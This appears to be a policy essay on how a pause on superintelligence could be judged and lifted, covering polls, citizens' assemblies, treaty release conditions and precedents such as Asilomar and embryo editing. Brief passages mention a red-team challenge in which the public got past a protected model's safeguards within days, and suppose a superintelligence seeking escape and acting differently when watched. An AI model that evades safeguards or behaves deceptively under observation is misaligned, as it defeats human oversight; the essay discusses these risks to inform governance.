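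A much larger set of interviews supports the same conclusion. In December 2025, 80,508 users of Anthropic's Claude, in 159 countries, talked to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that unreliable AI, damage to jobs and the economy, and loss of human autonomy were the top concerns in virtually every region. Hopes varied more, with starting a business more common in Africa and South Asia, and help managing their lives more common among North Americans. People in East Asia were the most likely to hope for personal transformation or financial independence.

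The comparison is rough because the interviews covered only people who already used Claude. Anthropic also assigned each person one main hope but any number of concerns, so several common fears could appear near the top everywhere. Some fears varied a lot by region, with 17% of interviewees in Western Europe worried about surveillance and privacy, compared with 7% in East Asia.

The public constitution is evidence on the other side. More than half of its principles describe what the AI should do, such as being friendly, and all of them had strong support in both opinion groups. But being friendly to one user takes nothing away from anyone else, and goals become harder to agree on when they determine who gets the benefits of AI.

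Some prohibitions are also contested because somebody loses by them. Of the people in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study who mentioned guardrails, the limits on what an AI will say or do, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them, often as censorship. In Anthropic's interviews, almost as many people worried that AI was too restricted (11.7%) as worried about malicious use (13.0%). People probably agree most on preventing harms that benefit almost nobody, such as an AI escaping human control, and much less on preventing things that some people want.

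A pause that begins when AI threatens one of those widely rejected harms is therefore more plausibly based on shared values than one that lasts until AI serves a list of positive ideals. But people who fear the same harm may disagree about how much to give up to avoid it. One entrepreneur in Uganda told Anthropic's interviewer that funding was very hard to get in Africa and that building working technology was probably the only way into the market. Someone in that position could fear losing control of AI as much as someone in California does, and still have more to lose from a pause.

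## Who decides whether the condition is met?

Someone has to decide whether a values condition is met, because people who fear the same harm can want different amounts of caution. A safety condition also needs a judge, because experts interpret the same tests differently. The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its prohibition until there is scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in", but it doesn't specify who would decide when either exists.

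### Five possible judges

| Judge | Where its authority comes from | What it knows | How it could be captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | It owns the model | Most about its own model, little about what the public will accept | It loses money if it says no |
| A government | Law and, in democracies, elections | Whatever its testers and spies report | Lobbying, or its own wish to beat a rival state |
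| An expert panel | Technical knowledge | Most about safety in general | Through whoever appoints it, or members who depend on the industry for money |
| The whole public, by poll or vote | Everyone has an equal say | What people want, but little about the model | The wording of the question, and advertising |
| Randomly chosen citizens | They resemble the public and have studied the evidence | What their briefings contain | Through whoever writes the briefings, or because unusual people agree to attend |

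Companies know their own models best, but technical knowledge doesn't settle whether a risk is worth taking. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Sam Altman's view that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits" of AI. Altman may be right, but running OpenAI does not entitle him to accept those bad things on everyone else's behalf.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and nobody oversees the new body. If the new body also decided when a pause could end, the companies that fund it would be judging their own models,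 and no higher authority could overturn their decision.

A government can enforce its decisions, but the current American one already opposes slowing AI development. In September Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development, and an official at the Federal Trade Commission said the country had to win the race "absolutely". Voters can replace the government, but only at scheduled elections, in which they also weigh many other issues.

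Expert panels are the obvious choice to judge whether a safety condition is met, but their verdicts depend on who sits on them. Suppose "broad scientific consensus" means that 90% of a panel of 20 must agree. Three members can then block approval indefinitely, so whoever appoints three has a veto. If a simple majority is enough, whoever appoints eleven can secure approval.

Experts can estimate how likely a system is to escape control, and say how unsure they are, but a computer scientist has no more authority than a nurse to decide whether a 1% chance is acceptable. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* makes a similar distinction. It considers assemblies exceptionally well suited to working out what a society values and how much risk it will accept, which does not usually require them to diagnose a technical incident.

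### What would count as strong public buy-in?

Most Americans want AI to slow down, according to nearly every poll. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls by organisations with no stake in a pause. The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the Statement, has also run its own polls. Hardin reported the first, and the institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports the second.

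| Sponsor and date | Sample | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Should superintelligence wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable? | 64% yes |
| Fox News, January 2026 | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | Prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety, with strong public support? | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
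| CBS News/YouGov, mid-September 2026 | 2,051 adults | What should companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac, late September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the pace or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the pace, 5% move faster |
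| AP-NORC, late September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov, October 2026 | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls are the most useful to compare, because both offered "stop" as an answer and were conducted about a week apart. Two and a half times as many people chose it in Quinnipiac's poll. Some of the gap may come from the news, since OpenAI paused training of its latest models on 25 September, while Quinnipiac was interviewing. But Quinnipiac's question, unlike CBS's, also gave a reason to stop and implied that the stop would end. People seem to like a conditional pause much more than one without conditions. Support for either also depends on party. In the CBS poll, 68% of Democrats wanted companies to stop or slow down,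 compared with 41% of Republicans.

The institute's February poll is more favourable to its cause than the others. In its main question, people chose between two packages. One combined human control with protection for children, privacy rights and liability for companies, and the other offered fast progress with light rules. People preferred the first by 80% to 10%, but someone who cared only about children would have chosen it too. The question about superintelligence was narrower, but it combined the safety and values conditions in one sentence, so nobody could accept only the first. The Wall Street Journal's poll has a similar flaw. Austin reports that 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place, but some of them may just not want a data centre nearby.

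Even the best of these polls measures support for a ban until the public agrees to lift it, not whether the public agrees. To measure buy-in, a pollster would have to say that scientists now consider a particular system safe, describe who would control it, and ask whether to build it. No pollster can truthfully say that yet, and answers to a hypothetical version might change completely once the system was real.

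The threshold is just as unsettled. In February, 22% of voters neither agreed nor disagreed with the prohibition, so support was 69% of everyone or 88% of those who took a side. The poll's margin of error was 4.7 points, so a result of 62% would not reliably show that support had reached a required 60%. A harder problem is that a worldwide majority could include countries where most people object. If 90% of people approved of superintelligence in countries with three-fifths of the world's population, and 20% approved in the rest, the total would be 62%. That might pass for the "solid majority" that Häggström wants, even though most people in countries that together have more than three billion inhabitants would have said no.

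Nobody has the data for a worldwide count. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025 and found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. China was not among the 25, and independent pollsters can't freely ask political questions there. Data on whether people want a pause is even scarcer, particularly in Africa, Central Asia and the Middle East. Most people who answer have also spent only a few seconds on the question. As Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, polls give only broad indications of how people would judge a specific proposal.

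### A global citizens' assembly

In September 2026 Landemore and Tang proposed that a global citizens' assembly should set the pace of frontier AI. Its members would reflect humanity's diversity, and it would be independent of national governments and of the AI companies, which define the risk thresholds that outside evaluators apply. Landemore and Tang describe the rivalry between states as a stag hunt, in which each player does best if all cooperate but does badly if it cooperates alone, and they give the assembly the role of witness.

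They favour choosing members by lottery, which Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed three years earlier in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. A lottery makes bribery difficult, because nobody knows in advance whom to bribe, and members don't have to worry about re-election. It also works with few people. If 60% of humanity held some view, a truly random assembly of 100 would have a majority for it about 97% of the time. Higher thresholds are less reliable. If 70% of humanity would approve a system and the rules required two-thirds, an assembly of 100 would wrongly refuse more than one time in five.

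An assembly of 100 people, with seats allocated by population, would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. An American president is unlikely to let it decide when American companies may train a model. Washington might also doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely, since their government has strong views on the subject and they would have to return home. Beijing might similarly distrust whichever foundation paid for the meetings. An assembly that is formally independent of governments can still fail to give a credible judgment on whether the condition is met if the two governments that matter most don't trust it.

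A month before the September essay, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, laid out a fuller process with a broader task. People would say what AI is for, what it must never do and who should govern it. There would be three tiers:

1. Chatbots would consult hundreds of millions of their users and produce a draft constitution for AI within months, with results for each region so that disagreements stay visible.
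2. People would deliberate with one another online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct the draft.
3. Countries would hold citizens' assemblies, and referendums where possible. A final global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, would ratify, amend or replace the result.

Landemore chose this order because time may be short. If superintelligence arrives early, there is at least a draft.

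The first tier gives the companies a large role in a process meant to restrain them. They would own the channel, and their models would summarise what people said. Landemore concedes that the resulting document would have limited legitimacy and that the models are not neutral. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 frontier models with survey answers from 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualist than any society surveyed. Weinberg (2026) doubts that democratic institutions yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI. The companies have less influence over the third tier, which is also the slowest. The September version is safer for judging whether a pause may end, because it keeps the laboratories out from the beginning.

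Landemore says the constitution would bind governments only in the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but campaigners would cite it and governments that flouted it would lose standing. She adds that governments that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and preferential supplies of chips. That would be a real penalty for most countries, but the United States controls much of the chip supply through its companies and export rules, so the threat is weakest against one of the two countries the process most needs to restrain.

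Some arrangements would make a citizens' assembly's decisions more binding. Democracy Without Borders describes an earlier suggestion by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas that a worldwide citizens' assembly should join or replace OpenAI's appointed board, which would give the assembly legal power over one company. A legislature could also pass a law on pauses that bars a regulator from lifting a halt until the assembly votes in favor. The assembly's authority would then come from an elected parliament, which could take it back.

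### What earlier assemblies achieved

Ireland's citizens' assembly, made up of 99 citizens and a judge, is the best-known success. In 2017 it recommended loosening the country's constitutional near-ban on abortion. The government held a referendum the next year, and 66% voted to repeal the ban. The assembly had studied a narrow question, and voters made the final decision.

France held a broader assembly from 2019 to 2020, in which 150 randomly selected people drew up 149 proposals for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. President Macron had promised to pass their work on "without filter", but he rejected three proposals outright, and the government weakened or delayed many others. In 2021 the members met again and graded the government's response 3.3 out of 10. The assembly cost about €5.4 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model, so money is not the obstacle to holding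 one on AI.

The 2021 Global Assembly on climate is the nearest model for Landemore and Tang's plan. Its organisers chose 100 places by a lottery weighted by population, local groups recruited candidates there, and a second lottery picked one person from each place. The members deliberated online for almost 70 hours, many through interpreters, and presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. They showed that a farmer without a computer and an office worker on another continent could deliberate together. But the negotiators had never agreed to respond, and an evaluation by Nicole Curato and colleagues found little effect on the talks. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) describe a successor that would again begin with climate, and they see potential for such a body in AI.

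Technology companies have also run large exercises. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. It later held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people. In 2023 OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to develop ways of collecting public input. It said in its call for applications, quoted in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, that the experiments were not meant to bind its decisions, at least for the time being. The companies set the topics for these exercises, which did not include whether to build more powerful models.

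Taiwan came closer to giving an assembly on AI real influence. In 2024, when Tang was digital minister, the government texted 200,000 random numbers about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI-generated images of celebrities. Several hundred people then deliberated online, and within months Taiwan had a law making platforms liable for such advertisements. Tang is naturally proud of this, but the sequence of events supports the claim that the assembly had influence. However, this was an easy case, because almost no one except fraudsters defends fake advertisements.

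Governments acted on the Irish and Taiwanese results because they had asked a specific question and were ready to use the answer. Neither is yet true for superintelligence. *AI and Democratic Publics* raises a deeper objection to relying on lotteries and deliberation, arguing that healthy democracies depend on lasting publics that shape how people act together. An assembly disbands after its last session, so if a government then ignored the assembly's refusal to end a pause, the pressure would have to come from parties, unions, churches and protest movements.

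### The closest precedent: editing human embryos

In December 2015 an international summit of scientists, doctors and ethicists in Washington considered whether anyone should edit the genes of an embryo and start a pregnancy with it. Changes of this kind pass to later generations. The organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The Statement on Superintelligence sets very similar conditions, in the same order.

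The second condition did not last long. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies said clinical trials might be permissible, but only for serious diseases, with no reasonable alternative and under strict oversight. Instead of consensus, it asked for continuing public participation, which a regulator can arrange even if the public never agrees.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. No societal consensus supported this, in China or anywhere else, and other methods could already prevent infection. Yet he told Alta Charo, a co-chair of the 2017 committee, that he had complied with its criteria. Neither the summit nor the committee had appointed anyone to decide beforehand whether an experiment met the criteria, so he made that judgment himself.

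Existing rules did not stop He Jiankui. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade implanting gene-edited embryos but carried no serious penalty, and the project became public through a journalist and He Jiankui himself. In 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. By then a third child had been born. China made implanting such embryos a specific crime in 2021.

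After the scandal, scientists disagreed about whether to bring back the consensus condition. In 2019 Eric Lander and 17 colleagues called in Nature for a moratorium of perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, and found broad societal consensus at home. They did not require unanimity, and each government would judge for itself whether consensus existed. In 2020 an international commission convened by the American academies and Britain's Royal Society asked for "extensive societal dialogue" rather than consensus before a country decided. The safety condition, meanwhile, had become more precise at each stage, and the commission spent most of its report on a detailed technical path to a first use.

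No one has declared either condition met. A third summit, in London in 2023, concluded that editing embryos for pregnancy "remains unacceptable at this time", because neither the safety standards nor the governance was in place. In a 2020 survey of national policies, 75 of 96 countries prohibited such editing and none expressly allowed it. In May 2025 three international bodies for cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium, and later that year start-ups in the United States were raising money for research towards edited babies.

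The norm has held better than the 2018 births suggest. He Jiankui broke it, nearly all his peers condemned him, and no wave of imitators followed. But they had little to gain by following him. Edited embryos offer most families few advantages over screening ordinary ones, and no government thinks it will lose a war without them. A company that broke a pause on superintelligence could expect far larger rewards. On the other hand, He Jiankui needed only a small team and a cooperative clinic, whereas frontier training needs data centres that inspectors can find.

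The clearest warning for anyone drafting a values condition is that expert committees redefined "consensus" as something they could deliver, with the fair excuse that nobody could say what consensus would look like. A drafter could protect the condition by fixing the test in advance, for instance a two-thirds vote of an assembly followed by a referendum, and by forbidding the body that judges safety to change it. The 2015 organisers rightly wanted agreement on each proposed application, which the Statement does not require. People could then have accepted an edit to prevent a fatal disease and refused one for height. The public could likewise be asked about one AI system with a known purpose and known owners instead of superintelligence in general, because people can answer that question.

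However, Lander and colleagues' solution of national consensus is poorly suited to AI. If Britain allows edited embryos and Germany does not, Germans can mostly live by their own rule, but no country could opt out of a superintelligence that another had approved.

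## How would a pause end?

Even a judge that every country trusted would need a written condition for ending the pause. The condition matters from the start, because governments will hesitate to join a pause if they can't see how it would end. Negotiators could reassure them with a loose condition, such as "adequate safeguards", but companies would then have a reason to do the minimum that fits those words. OpenAI promised in September 2026 to resume training once it was confident in its safeguards, which gave outsiders no criterion they could check.

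Finke observes that writers on AI treaties have focused on the restrictions and paid little attention to how they would end. Some people see this gap as an obstacle to getting a treaty. Finke imagines that NATO's members and China have capped training compute, while some less capable countries stay outside the agreement. In this scenario, no signatory can switch off another's chips, so the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation.

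### Four tests and seven conditions

Finke judges release conditions by four tests. An accurate condition is met only when the danger has fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper and opponents of AI try to block it. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether it has been met. A condition preserves sovereignty if governments keep a plausible way out in case they change their minds, and it has good precedent if it worked in earlier treaties.

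Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order depends on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

| What would relax the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
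| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No stated condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions that a new body writes later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

A treaty without a release condition can still end. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end it at any time if they all agree, and one party can leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks the second rule might apply if a country outside the treaty caught up. But many people, including Finke, have already anticipated this possibility, so a government would struggle to argue that it was unforeseen.

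A pause could end on a fixed date, which is easy to check, but the date would arrive whether or not anyone was safer. Companies could also spend the last months preparing huge training runs. Ending the pause after a period without AI incidents is risky too, because a lack of incidents while models are capped is little evidence that stronger models are safe, and someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident on purpose. A single global AI project would end the race between companies, but it would still need rules for when to go ahead. If the treaty required a particular country to join the project, that country could prolong the pause by refusing.

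Progress in preparedness is the only condition that Finke grades high for accuracy. Preparedness here covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. A council of experts might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the cap, but governments could reject its estimate or weigh the risks differently. The council could instead judge whether researchers had achieved a narrower result, such as a mathematical proof that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs, or a full explanation of how a capable model reaches its answers.

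Even a narrow test can mislead, so a pause that ends when a model passes one could end too soon. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Scher and colleagues suggest similar conditions for lifting their draft US–China agreement: a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored AI project. They leave the details open. A record built on models below the cap would also be weaker evidence about models above it.

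Finke's grades are judgements, labelled a "qualitative assessment" in the table, and they are not entirely consistent. Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in the text but medium in the table. Finke does not add up the grades, but doing so shows how much the ranking depends on the weight given to each test. If high counts as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, and all four tests matter equally, the fixed time limit comes first with 9 points and preparedness gets 8. If accuracy counts four times, sovereignty three times and verifiability twice, preparedness comes first with 23 and the time limit gets 19. Lowering the accuracy grade for preparedness to medium, which the public challenge might justify, would then put the absence of incidents first with 21. The grades help show the trade-offs each condition involves, but they aren't enough to determine which is best.

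### Five years to write the conditions

Finke recommends combining several of these conditions. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose release conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. These would need the signatories' approval. If the signatories could not agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

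The idea comes from the treaties that protect the ozone layer. In 1985 the Vienna Convention committed countries mainly to research, and two years later the Montreal Protocol set binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Because AI advances much faster than ozone loss, Finke would set the limits at once and leave only the release conditions for later.

A signatory could also withdraw earlier, at four months' notice, by citing extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a country outside the treaty that acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished.

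Getting every signatory to accept the conditions could be hard. NATO has 32 members, so with China there would be 33 signatories. If each independently had a 90% chance of accepting, the chance of all 33 accepting would be only 3%. Finke therefore suggests that approval by a smaller group might be enough.

The larger weakness is that the treaty would expire if governments failed to agree. A government that wanted to build superintelligence could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait, even if nobody had learned to build it safely. The Statement on Superintelligence would instead keep its prohibition by default. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short, and they are prepared for a halt of decades. A compromise would be to let the cap rise slowly if talks failed, perhaps doubling each year. Governments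 would then know before signing how the pause could end, and developers would not suddenly be free to train models of any size.

The new organisation would also have to work out how to approve a model. Carlsmith thinks an international body would find it much harder to approve further progress than to halt it, because its evaluators might need to see algorithms that governments and companies want to keep secret. Negotiators could leave that problem until after the halt began, but they would need a solution quickly if they could not sustain the halt for long.

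### How states leave treaties

Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer. None includes criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its goal. They mainly specify what a state must do to leave before then. The lack of such criteria is understandable for biological weapons, which nobody expects to become safe. Most proposed AI pauses, however, are meant to end once development can safely continue, so negotiators would have few examples to copy.

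The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size and number of warships. No party could leave for about fourteen years, and ending the treaty required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, which ended the treaty for every party at the end of 1936. The Japanese navy had already begun to design the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed. Two years' notice was a useful warning because a battleship took about four years to build. A country with idle chips and a finished design for a model would need much less time to produce it after giving notice.

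In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. The treaty allowed a party to leave if extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests", and President George W. Bush cited the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states. Russia objected, but the treaty let each party judge its own interests. The day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, another nuclear agreement.

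North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was far less orderly. The treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003, a few weeks after expelling the international inspectors, it announced that it was leaving with immediate effect, as though the earlier notice still counted. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The United States and many other countries still do not recognise the withdrawal, but that has not brought the inspectors back.

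An AI treaty could require inspectors to stay and chips to remain under monitoring until the notice period ended, though it could not guarantee that a departing state would comply. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that under certain conditions a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest. A government that joined for that reason might leave once it thought the conditions had changed. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, partly because the naval treaty was fairly successful and the later withdrawals caused disputes.

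### The recombinant DNA pause

Scientists once paused a whole line of research and then agreed on how to resume it. In the early 1970s, they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They often used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, so some feared that an altered strain could escape and spread disease.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The pause was to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The letter also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to consider setting up a committee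 to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

The recombinant DNA pause was voluntary, and many scientists protested, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Despite some strong opposition, the meeting decided that most of the research should go ahead with safeguards.

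The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with airlocks and showers. Some experiments stayed off limits, including work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. In July 1976 the NIH replaced these interim proposals with detailed guidelines. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

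The NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. It relaxed them within a few years, as experience showed that the dangers were minimal. Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists had by then done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health.

The pause was easier to lift because the letter required scientists either to understand the hazards better or to find a way to contain them. They found a way to contain the hazards first, and Berg admits that the meeting had few data on which to base a scientific judgement. If the letter had required both containment and better understanding, the pause might have lasted for years. The meeting could also allow the safer experiments first, because the letter covered specific kinds of work and the attendees sorted them by risk.

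The scientists bound by the pause had reasons both to make it work and to end it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen signed the letter calling for the pause, although their cloning experiments had helped to cause the alarm. They wanted to continue their research, and they knew that politicians might write the rules if scientists did not. AI companies are in a similar position, but they have far more money at stake than university biologists had in 1974.

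Containment is also harder to trust in AI. Biologists could measure how many weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory, but nobody can run an equivalent test on a superintelligence, which might look for a way out and behave differently when it knew people were watching. The good outcome doesn't show that the scientists at Asilomar had enough evidence to restart. They guessed correctly that the remaining risk was acceptable, but a wrong guess about superintelligence could leave no one to correct it.

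### Could a pause last for ever?

Elmore, in *Holly Elmore's shortform*, recalls several people telling her they feared a successful pause would mean human-level AI "will never get built". She thought this very unlikely. Wolajacy shares the fear, expecting investors to leave and not come back. Grace replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people will probably not forget about it. She also suspects that the fear comes from trusting future people too little. Someone who refuses to stop now because later generations might choose not to restart is accepting a huge risk to keep the decision for the present generation.

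The recombinant DNA pause supports Grace's view, but the moratorium on commercial whaling shows that a pause can continue long after its planned review. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1986 season and to review the decision by 1990. Its scientists developed a cautious method for setting catch limits, which the commission accepted in 1994 but never used to allow commercial hunting. Lifting the moratorium takes three-quarters of the votes, and by then many members objected to killing whales at all. The moratorium was still in force four decades after it began, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling.

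A temporary pause can therefore outlast its original reason, especially if it continues by default and lifting it takes a large majority. But few countries had much to gain from whale meat, and those that cared most hunted anyway. Many governments and companies would have a strong reason to restart AI development, so a long pause seems more likely to collapse than to become permanent. Grace is probably right about the odds. Scheduling a review, and letting a simple majority relax the cap once independent experts find that the safety conditions are met, would reduce the remaining risk of a permanent pause without ending the pause automatically.

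### A release condition about values

Members of the whaling commission who had agreed to wait until hunting was sustainable later argued about whether hunting was right, so the commission ended up with a condition about values that nobody had written down. The same could happen to a pause on superintelligence that mentioned only safety. Finke's conditions are mostly about safety, though they allow for plans to deal with job losses, and Finke thinks a global AI project could make development more democratic.

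Berg doubts that a meeting like Asilomar could settle a dispute about values. The scientists there disagreed about a risk, but they all wanted the research to continue. People who object to an experiment on religious or ethical grounds have much less reason to compromise, and Berg thinks such disputes may have only a political solution, by majority rule. If he is right, a release condition about values has to specify a vote rather than require consensus.

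The treaty would have to say which system people were voting on, who could vote and what majority was needed. It would also have to limit repeat votes, because a company that could call one every year might eventually win by luck. If each vote had an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance of at least one approval in five annual votes would be 67%. Requiring a wait of several years after a refusal, unless the proposal had changed substantially, would make this less likely without making the refusal permanent.

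The values built into the system need a separate test. Voters might approve an AI on the understanding that it would refuse to help its owner seize power, so independent testers would have to look for cases where it did help.

Such a condition would do well on verifiability, at least for the vote count, and badly on precedent, two of Finke's four tests. Its accuracy would depend on whether voters understood what they were approving. Sovereignty would be the hardest test to meet, because a worldwide vote could overrule a country's own citizens, while a separate vote in every country would let any one country block the rest.

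Approval would also have to come in stages. Voters could approve one increase in the cap, see how the new models affected their lives, and refuse the next increase if they disliked the effects. A single vote on superintelligence would not allow this, because voters might be unable to withdraw their consent once someone had built it.
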